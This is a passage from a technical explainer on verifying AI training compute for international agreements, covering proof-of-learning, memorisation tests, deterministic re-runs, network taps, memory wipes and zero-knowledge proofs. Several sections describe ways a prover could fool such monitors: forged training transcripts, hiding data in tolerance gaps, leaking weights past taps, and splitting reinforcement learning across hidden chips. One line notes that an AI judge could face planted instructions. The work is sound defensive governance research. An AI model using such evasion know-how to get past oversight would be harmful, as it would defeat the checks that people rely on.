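The 90% guarantee covers only runs of at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the limit. A snapshot from before a run passes 10²⁶ FLOP does not show a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The formula therefore counts only snapshots from the second 10²⁶ FLOP of a run, and a run that ends just after the limit leaves almost none of these. To catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP with the same confidence, the verifier can halve H, which doubles the inspections to about 2,500 a month.

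Detection may also come as late as 30 days after the run ends, when the developer already has the model and may have copied it. A lower H would give an earlier warning but would again require more inspections.

The value for a assumes that every chip works at its full 16-bit speed. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would need more chips, so about 500 inspections would be enough. Training in an 8-bit format could double the chip's speed and bring the number of inspections back up to about 2,500.

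The most demanding assumption is that all 20 million chips take snapshots, which today's chips do not do. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade, and there are far more chips now. The calculation therefore shows how much inspection a future system would need. It also excludes undeclared chips, which these inspections would never reach.

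Exemptions would create a similar gap. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until someone found a way, some chips would have to go without snapshots. If 1% of the world's chips were exempt, they could complete five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in a month.

Finally, a snapshot is useful only if the verifier can tell an honest record of the run from an invented one. A single shard does not reveal how large the run was, so owners would need records for every training job on the sampled chips, including small ones. Shavit leaves open how to check those records with a method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool.

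## Re-running parts of a declared training run

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors collect hashes of the weights in a chip's memory, and the owner gives them a record of the run that supposedly produced those weights. The most direct way to test the record is to repeat some of the training.

The record is a training transcript. It contains the code, the settings, the random seed, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during the run, called checkpoints. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart after a fault.

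The prover first commits to the transcript by publishing a hash of it. The verifier waits for this hash before choosing some segments at random, where a segment is the training between two checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed data with the listed settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the prover knew the choice in advance, it could run those segments honestly and invent the rest.

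### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They mainly wanted to help the owner of a stolen model show that it had done the work of training it. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The prover trains as usual and records the settings, the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples. It saves the weights every k steps.
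2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
4. For each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves.
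5. The verifier re-runs the k steps behind each of those moves and accepts the result if

distance(re-run weights, reported weights) ≤ δ

One failure is enough to reject the whole proof. The tolerance δ is necessary because an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. It must be larger than the error of an honest re-run but smaller than the distance between two models trained independently on the same data.

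If the segments are short, the error from re-running them is much smaller than the distance between independent models. With ResNet-20, a small image classifier, re-running one step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps from the same starting weights and with the same data order, the error grew to about 96% of that distance, so comparing only the final weights would have been useless.

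Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts that other researchers soon produced false proofs with less computation. Some forgeries exploited the tolerance, using made-up data that led from one chosen checkpoint to the next closely enough to pass. Others exploited the limited number of checkpoints a verifier can re-run. If that number is small, a transcript with a modest share of false checkpoints will usually pass. Re-running the segments where the model's weights moved most also lets a forger predict which segments will be checked. Nobody has yet designed a version that is provably hard to fool, partly because the theory of training is too weak to support such a proof.

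### Fixing the seed and testing for recent memories

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed repairs that defeat all the forgeries published by then. They also tackled the harder problem of showing what data produced a model, not only that someone did the training work.

One repair takes away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or data order. The prover must calculate its random seed from the training data:

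seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a short random number that lets a developer try several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed and a completely different order, so a forger cannot tailor documents to a position in the run. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the documents' hashes alone.

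The other repair relies on a habit of language models. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage then fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts. For an honest transcript, memorisation of each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that immediately follows it. An invented checkpoint won't show this peak. The test only requires running the model on a small sample of the data, which is cheap enough to do for every checkpoint.

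The verifier can also use memorisation to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. Suppose the verifier measures how much the model's memorisation of unseen texts changed during a segment, and finds the value below which the lowest 10% fall. About 10% of any declared texts the prover skipped should also fall below that value. If only 2% of all the declared texts do, the prover skipped at most about 20% of them (2% divided by 10%).

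The main experiments used GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated several kinds of cheating:

| False record | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two different runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data listed before it |
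| Invented checkpoints between real ones | The expected memorisation peak was missing, even with a 1% sample of the data |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimated limit on skipped data rose enough to reveal even the 5% case |
| Secretly added 50% more of the same kind of data, or 5% of a different kind, to one segment | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment could confirm the problem |

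With a 1% sample, the verifier needs about 1.3% as much compute for the new tests as the original training used. Choi and colleagues also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found the same memorisation effect, which was clearer in larger models. But the effect weakened near the end of training, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2, so somebody still needs to test it on frontier models.

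The tests can miss small additions of data, so they cannot rule out a few copyrighted books or a planted backdoor. They may also miss small direct edits to the weights. The seed rule does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its own training data during the run and nobody can hash that data in advance.

### Why honest runs give different numbers

Verifiers would not need the tolerance that forgers exploited if honest re-runs matched exactly. Re-runs usually differ because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which numbers are added. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, and then adding −10²⁰ gives 0. Adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ first gives 0, and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

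Even with ordinary numbers, the order of addition can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order with 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375.

A GPU splits each long sum among many threads and then combines the partial totals. Chips with different numbers of cores split the sum differently, which changes the order of addition. The order can also change on a single chip, because software libraries use a different split when the batch (the inputs processed together) changes size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified this effect of batch size as the main reason that a language model can answer the same prompt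 differently even when it always picks the most likely word.

Some programs let each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary from run to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this happens mainly in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can grow into the drift that Jia and colleagues saw.

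### Recording the differences or removing them

Srivastava and colleagues let the order of arithmetic operations vary but stop the resulting rounding differences from spreading. The trainer calculates in a higher precision than the model needs, rounds after each layer, and logs which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary. The auditor, working on a different type of GPU, uses the log to round the same way. Across three types of NVIDIA GPU, this method exactly reproduced a full training run of an image classifier and the fine-tuning of GPT-2. It took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

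Storage is a bigger problem. The compressed log for GPT-2 took 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, a run on 15.6 trillion tokens would produce about 550 petabytes, and the log for a larger model would take more space per token. Almost all of that log is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. Coarser rounding removed the differences in these tests, though it slowed training further.

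Another approach is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) did this with a software library called RepOps. The library increased the training time of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 67% on an NVIDIA A100 and by 374% on the older T4. It worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, whereas frontier runs use lower-precision numbers and many GPUs.

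Arun and colleagues built RepOps for refereed delegation, in which a customer pays at least two companies to train the same model. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they disagree. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where they disagree, and repeats only that operation to see who was wrong. The customer gets the right model as long as one of the companies is honest.

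Paying for two complete training runs of a frontier model would rarely make sense, but the same procedure could settle a dispute over one segment. If a regulator's re-run did not match a developer's checkpoint, a neutral expert could repeat the single operation where the two runs diverged, so a court would not have to trust either side.

Developers increasingly want exact repeatability for their own reasons. It helps them find faulty hardware and trace sudden failures in training. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can otherwise calculate different probabilities for the same words.

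The slowdown from deterministic computation depends heavily on the software. Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order programs for inference lost about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), and a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. For training, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic version of attention, a central part of a language model, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the backward pass of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast, which recovers part of the loss.

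DeepSeek has gone further than these experiments by making its whole V4 training system deterministic. Each part of a chip keeps its own partial total, and the software adds the totals in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as minimal but gives no overall figure. Because a developer of large models chose to do this without any regulator asking, it is harder for others to argue that it is impractical.

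A verifier may also be able to reproduce the rounding without asking the prover to change anything. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that ordinary inference software gives identical results if the verifier knows the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Most of these stay fixed, so the prover has to log only about one extra number per step.

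Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chip models on an ordinary processor. In a test of one attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) does something similar for matrix multiplication. A rival state could therefore check some results without owning the other side's chips. Exact matching can also reveal unreported changes to the software or batch size, since these often alter the rounding errors. However, Cankaya tested only inference. The method fails where threads add numbers in a random order, so a training run would first need deterministic software for the backward pass.

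### How many segments to re-run

The calculation works like the one for sampling chips. If a share f of the segments in a long run is false, the verifier must re-run n segments to have a probability P of picking at least one false one, where

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of segments that is false | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
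| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of segments a verifier must re-run hardly depends on the length of the run, so sampling is relatively cheap for large models. Suppose Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, into 10,000 equal segments. If 10% of them were false, a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Re-running those 29 would take about 89,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 chips, and cost about $180,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If only 1% were false, the same chance would require 299 segments and cost about $1.8 million, compared with $62 million for repeating the whole run.

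Shorter segments would take less compute to re-run but require more checkpoints. The weights of this model take up 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill 8.1 petabytes, not counting the additional data needed to resume training. If runs are exactly repeatable, the prover can avoid most of this storage by saving a hash of every checkpoint, keeping only a few full copies, and regenerating the others when the verifier asks for them.

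The table's figures hold only if every false segment fails the check. If a loose tolerance lets half of them through, a run that is 10% false behaves like one that is 5% false, and the verifier needs 59 segments for a 95% chance instead of 29. If the forger can make every false segment pass, checking more segments will not help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes a similar point about AI workflows with several stages. A very strict tolerance can make honest segments fail. If 1% of them do, checking 299 would produce about three false alarms. Exact repeatability removes both problems, which is a good reason to accept the overhead.

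Random sampling is also bad at finding fraud concentrated in one place. If a prover joins two different runs, only one segment in 10,000 may be false, and re-running 29 random segments would find it about 0.3% of the time. The tests from Choi and colleagues take little compute, so the verifier can apply them to every segment and then re-run the suspicious ones. The verifier still needs random re-runs as well, because they are better at catching small deviations spread across the whole run.

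### What it would take to repeat a whole run

According to Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a model's final weights depend not only on the code, data and settings, but also on the random numbers that the run actually used, the exact software versions, and the hardware with its drivers and network layout. Even the most demanding tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release all of a model's components, does not guarantee that someone else can rebuild identical weights.

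The verifier may also have fewer chips than the developer and so have to divide the work differently, which changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this for inference by fixing the order within and across GPUs. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) extends exact matching across different layouts to reinforcement learning. This could close part of the gap that Choi and colleagues left, because a verifier could regenerate the answers that the model trained on. But if the model searched the web or used other tools during training, the developer would also need to have saved the results, since the same search may return different ones a month later.

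A verifier can already repeat the full training run of a small model. The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in less than five hours. A large developer or a government could afford $62 million to repeat one run like Llama's, but a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers it was checking. Full repetition therefore makes sense for small open models and perhaps for a rare, serious dispute. In other cases, a verifier has to re-run a sample of the training instead.

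Even sampling requires the developer to let someone use its code, data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first and bring the actual files to a secure cluster for the check. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but the verifier's software would still have to read the files. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this in principle, though they would take much more computation.

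### Other runs on the same chips

Re-running segments of a training transcript shows that the declared data and code produced the declared weights. It does not show whether the developer also trained another, undeclared model, so an accurate transcript can still leave out most of what the developer did.

To rule that out, the verifier has to compare the transcripts with the available hardware. The 5,000 H100s in the earlier registry example could do up to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit work in 120 days. If the developer's transcripts account for 2 × 10²⁵, the chips could have done another 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is enough for an undeclared run above the EU's threshold. Weight snapshots could show whether such a run took place on those chips.

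## Recording network traffic and recomputing samples of it

Weight snapshots could reveal a training run a developer left out of its transcripts, but today's chips do not take them. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a data-centre cable, works with chips already in use. Those chips need data from outside the data centre, and their results are of little use until they are sent out of it. A verifier that holds fingerprints of all this traffic can pick any part of it and ask the developer what computation produced it.

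### Why researchers moved the monitor off the chip

New AI hardware takes years to design and deploy, and a government can't be sure what a foreign factory has put inside it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

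Cankaya therefore recommends that the field stop looking for a processor both sides can trust. Each side would instead bring its own computers, all of them would do the same calculation, and no data would leave until the results agreed. Both sides would need to trust only a few optical parts that contain no electronics. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than strands of glass fused so that light entering one comes out of two, and inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope. Other parts let light through in only one direction, so a computer can receive data over a cable but can't send any back.

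### One request from the cable to the verdict

Data centres usually have separate frontend and backend networks. The frontend carries prompts, answers and files between the chips and the outside world. The backend links the chips to each other and carries far more data, such as the weight changes they exchange during training. Cankaya puts the taps on the frontend, where there is less traffic and much of it is readable text. For inference, each monitored unit could be a pod of a few hundred chips connected to the outside only through the frontend.

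Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot running in one of these pods:

1. The tap copies the question on its way in and the answer on its way out, along with everything else on the cable. It hashes this stream in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, without trying to interpret them.
2. The hashes go to the verifier through a splitter, so the prover receives the same signal. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
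3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes represents.
4. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the batch size.
5. This material goes into an isolated room inside the prover's own building. The room holds at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the model on the question again.
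6. Software in the room checks whether the work followed the rules, for example by looking for the model on an approved list.
7. The clusters compare verdicts, and if they agree, a short message goes to both sides.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of such a system, gives an example of the final message, which states that the exchange was "within-treaty" and that the input files reproduced the output's hash. The verifier never sees the question, the answer or the model.

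Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the fast chip the inputs but not the output the prover claimed. A sabotaged chip could not copy that output, so it could pass the check only by doing the computation correctly.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A recomputation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Treating every error as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, but routinely excusing errors could let a prover cheat. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate errors. The details of that procedure are still an open question.

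Checking compliance with the rules could also require judgement. Cankaya suggests that an AI model in the room could read a sampled exchange and decide whether it was, say, part of a fraud. The model would have to resist instructions planted in the text to mislead it.

Sampling reduces the amount of recomputation needed. As with training segments, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its outputs. If each check covers an 8,000-token answer and a chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, re-running all 3,000 takes about 3.3 GPU-hours. Even if the audit equipment were 100 times less efficient, 14 chips could do the work in a day.

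### What it would cost and what guards would watch

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Installation should take weeks or months and use parts that suppliers already make. These are targets, since nobody has yet built the whole system.

Physical security would be demanding. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Other sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts, perhaps taking some to a laboratory.

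A prover could try to send results around the taps, for example through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to use filters and jamming to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years.

The isolated room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there. Cankaya warns that even a leak of less than ten bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

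### Fingerprinting all the traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe a design for a tap that covers a whole data centre with 100,000 chips or more. They assume that the prover wants to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, that the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets, and that guards have ruled out every other connection.

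Hashing alone would not be enough, because a prover could hide a message in the packets' address labels or in the gaps between packets. The proposed Secure Gateway Device overwrites the parts of each label that a sender can choose freely, then releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The replacement values must be random and neither side may pick them, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. If at least one side chose at random, the other can't control the result.

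The verifier could also abuse the system by guessing a short piece of text, hashing the guess and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could find plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Their solution is to have each hash cover more text, and 100 packets per hash is enough to make guessing infeasible.

The largest remaining leak is through the text the model outputs. If re-runs don't match exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could use that tolerance to send out hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure from earlier experiments of about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for an unchecked token. At 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.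 By faking hardware failures, a prover could send only about 1 kilobit a day.

The prover could smuggle out much less data by replacing whole answers with it than by using the tolerance leak. If every false answer failed the check, and the verifier made 3,000 random checks a day on the same 200,000 chips, the prover would have a 95% chance of being caught by the time it had sent about 73 gigabytes. Spreading the data over more days would not help, because the verifier would make more checks. The tolerance leak could carry 432 gigabytes every day without failing a check, so exact repeatability matters much more here than extra sampling.

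Storage should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 chips, the prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, so the drives alone would use up most of a budget set at 1% of the chips' cost. But the estimate is based on an extremely wasteful format that wraps each token in about 200 bytes of labels, and better data management could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

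All these figures are estimates, since the device is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at that speed, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

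### Measuring what a re-run cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) replaces the pass-or-fail comparison with a measurement. The verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic and later picks random outputs. The prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each output well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

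The standard measure of this room is

unexplained information = −log₂(probability of the token)

If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of 99%, about 0.014 bits are unexplained, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 50%. Adding up these amounts across all tokens shows how much information could have left the building unnoticed, even if re-runs never match exactly. The verifier can then set a limit on the total instead of disputing each mismatch.

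The paper describes three ways to recompute the samples without revealing secrets. The prover could do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls, or they could use a zero-knowledge proof. The paper outlines a prototype and how to measure its leakage, but does not yet report measurements from a working system.

### Limiting the data and compute behind each output

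Repeating a computation shows that the prover described it accurately, but not whether it was training or inference, since both are equally repeatable. A verifier still has to tell them apart, preferably without reading the code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes distinguishing them by whether the workload is compartmentalised, meaning that it splits into small, separate pieces. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it.

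The prover first commits to a frozen copy of the model and its code. It then divides the recorded traffic into pairs of inputs and their outputs. For a randomly chosen pair, the prover has to reproduce the output using only the frozen copy and that input. The input and output must be below a size limit, and the computation must stay within a set budget.

Ordinary inference is easy to check this way, because each answer depends only on the frozen model and one conversation. A million-token conversation takes up about 2 megabytes, and processing it with Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the extra computation that very long texts require.

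Training doesn't fit this method, because each step builds on all the earlier ones. Reproducing Llama's final weights from scratch would take 15.6 trillion tokens of input and about 50 million times as much compute as the million-token conversation. A prover could try to present each training step as a separate input-output pair, but the input would then have to include the current weights, which take up 810 gigabytes, about 400,000 times the size of the conversation.

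A verifier can therefore set limits far above what inference needs and still far below what training needs. Reuter and colleagues argue that these limits would stop even training algorithms designed to get around the test. Other researchers need to try to break such a broad claim. If it holds, the verifier would not need to see the program, which would remove one of the main objections to recomputation.

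### Bandwidth limits, memory erasure and compute accounting

Taps and recomputation leave small gaps, but other measures could make those gaps less useful for hidden training. One is to disconnect the backend network and limit how much data each unit can send or receive over the frontend. Suppose an eight-chip server is limited to 10 megabytes per second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes up 200 bytes, inference needs only 3.2 megabytes per second. But sending one full set of weight changes for a 405-billion-parameter model, even in an 8-bit format, would take about 11 hours, whereas ordinary training exchanges them every few seconds.

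Limiting bandwidth reveals no secrets, because the verifier only has to check the limit. But a limit designed for text could make a video generation service unusable, because it sends much more data than a chatbot. Training methods that need little communication also weaken bandwidth limits, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses one of them as its adversarial test case.

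Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines bandwidth limits with small pods. If the design can't rule out frontier training altogether, it is meant to make training a model ten or more times the size of today's largest too expensive to attempt.

Training has to keep its latest weights somewhere, so a verifier could also require the prover to wipe a unit's memory regularly and then load only approved models. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains how to prove that the memory was wiped. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for some of them back. If the prover can return any number on request, it must have stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else.

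The prover might instead keep the numbers on another machine and fetch them when asked, so the verifier times the replies. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. That difference should be measurable, but nobody has demonstrated this over a data-centre network.

Amodo wants wipes to take minutes. In its first test, which used NVIDIA H200 equipment, wiping a full rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased, enough to hold over 120 copies of Llama 3.1 405B's weights. Solid-state drives cause much of the problem because they are slow to fill and have spare capacity that the server can't normally reach. Keeping these drives outside the monitored racks would help a lot. Cankaya estimates that wiping only a pod's faster working memory would take tens of minutes.

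Even a perfect tap would prevent only the export of large results, not hidden work or the export of small results. Reporting which of 1,000 secret experiments worked best, for example, takes only 10 bits. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest closing it by accounting for all the compute inside the data centre. The verifier would work out how much processing and memory the declared work needed, then compare that with what the hardware could have provided.

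This method works best when the chips are fully busy. During inference, chips often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the declared work may use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. If it used 40% at a site with 100,000 chips, the verifier would be unable to account for capacity equal to 60,000 chips. The prover could use the remaining capacity for dummy calculations that the verifier can check, but these would use electricity and might slow the service. A power meter on the building, like the one that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, gives separate evidence.

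### The pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. It uses DiFR, a statistical check that can identify an honest re-run despite small rounding differences. Amodo is working separately on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers in a research cluster.

The numbers published so far appear to cover individual parts, such as the 24-hour memory wipe. Neither company seems to have reported how often a complete system catches hidden training or how many false alarms it raises. Until one does, the case for these designs rests mostly on calculations and on similar equipment in other industries.

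### Whether to verify only inference

By late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether such a system should first try to show that the declared chips run only inference or to verify training itself. The inference check would suit an agreement to pause training.

The AI Futures Project favours starting with inference. A list of further work for *Plan A* includes building the capacity to convert data centres to inference-only use, and work on parts of this has reportedly begun. The practical case is strong because inference fits in small pods with modest traffic, which a verifier can record with ordinary taps. Training requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster backend network. Inference-only checks also keep training methods out of the recomputation room, because no one is supposed to be training models in an inference-only data centre.

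The strictness needed in the checks depends partly on how much compute is undeclared. If 0.1% of the world's compute is undeclared, slowing a cheater's training on declared chips by much more than 1,000 times gains little, because the cheater could then do more training on undeclared chips.

Critics doubt that current methods for verifying inference would slow training nearly that much. A developer using reinforcement learning could generate answers on monitored chips, which counts as inference, and update the weights on a much smaller number of hidden ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that wiping memory every few minutes, before new weights can fully reach the inference servers, would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. It suggests the same of reducing the hidden capacity of outputs to below 0.01%.

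Both are a long way off. Amodo's 24-hour wipe would have to become nearly 300 times faster to run every five minutes. The estimated leak of 0.1 bits per token is about 0.6% of what an unchecked token can carry, so recomputation would have to become about 60 times stricter. The essay allows about a year to put such measures in place. Its guess is that, unless AI greatly speeds up the research, developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that work around the measures, if that is possible at all.

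One reason to verify training is that regulators still rely on developers' own reports to enforce legal compute thresholds (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Proof that certain chips ran only inference would not show how much compute went into training a model.

The boundary between training and inference may also become less useful. Ansari expects the two to grow more alike, and so harder to distinguish. If models gain more of their ability from extra computation while answering, a ban on training would also do less to limit their abilities. Ansari finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

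Cankaya thinks neither total training compute nor the split between training and inference would reveal enough. A government could break an agreement by using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, without training anything. In the working paper, Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. The same evidence could later support checks on training, although those would need more equipment.

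One suggestion in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft is to begin by checking inference and to audit the models themselves until training checks are ready. Verifiers could eventually monitor training by sampling the backend cables at random, so that the prover never knows which one they are recording. Amodo is testing whether simple splitters can work at the speeds of those cables. Starting with inference makes sense for a pause, where acting quickly matters most and no large run is supposed to take place. An agreement that lets large runs continue under a limit would need training checks from the beginning.

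## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To re-run part of a training run, a verifier needs software that can read the developer's code, data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for this access. The developer produces a file that anyone can check to confirm that a declared computation took place, and the file reveals nothing else about the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that this assurance rests on cryptography, not on trust in a chipmaker. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one can take a thousand times as long as the computation.

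### Proving a multiplication without showing the numbers

Suppose a prover wants to show that two secret numbers multiply to 42, without revealing that they are 6 and 7. The prover works modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover also uses a kind of commitment that allows arithmetic, so anyone with commitments to two numbers can calculate a commitment to their sum, or to ten times the first plus the second.

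1. The prover picks two random masks, 20 and 55, and commits to 6, 7, 20 and 55.
2. It also commits to 6 × 55 + 7 × 20 = 470, which leaves 66, and to 20 × 55 = 1,100, which leaves 90.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 10.
4. The prover reveals 10 × 6 + 20 = 80, and 10 × 7 + 55 = 125, which leaves 24. The verifier uses the commitments to check both.
5. The verifier checks that 80 × 24 equals 42 × 10² + 66 × 10 + 90. Both sides leave 1. It does this through the commitments, without seeing the 66 or the 90.

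The 80 does not reveal the 6, because any other secret number could also have given 80 with a different mask. If the secret numbers did not multiply to 42, the two sides would match for at most two of the 101 possible challenges. Real systems use much larger primes, often about 256 bits long, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of passing. The prover can also calculate the challenge by hashing its commitments, so anyone can check the proof later.

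A training run contains too many multiplications to check one at a time. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck can check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of challenges. For functions that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

### From one training step to a whole run

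Take a model with a single weight, currently 3. The training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10. The model predicts 6, so its error is −4, and with a step size of a quarter, training changes the weight to 5. The prover commits to both weights and to the example, then proves that

prediction = old weight × input

error = prediction − answer

4 × (old weight − new weight) = error × input

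These equations contain only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the method above can handle them. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equations with matrices instead of single numbers, and adds others that carry the error back through the layers.

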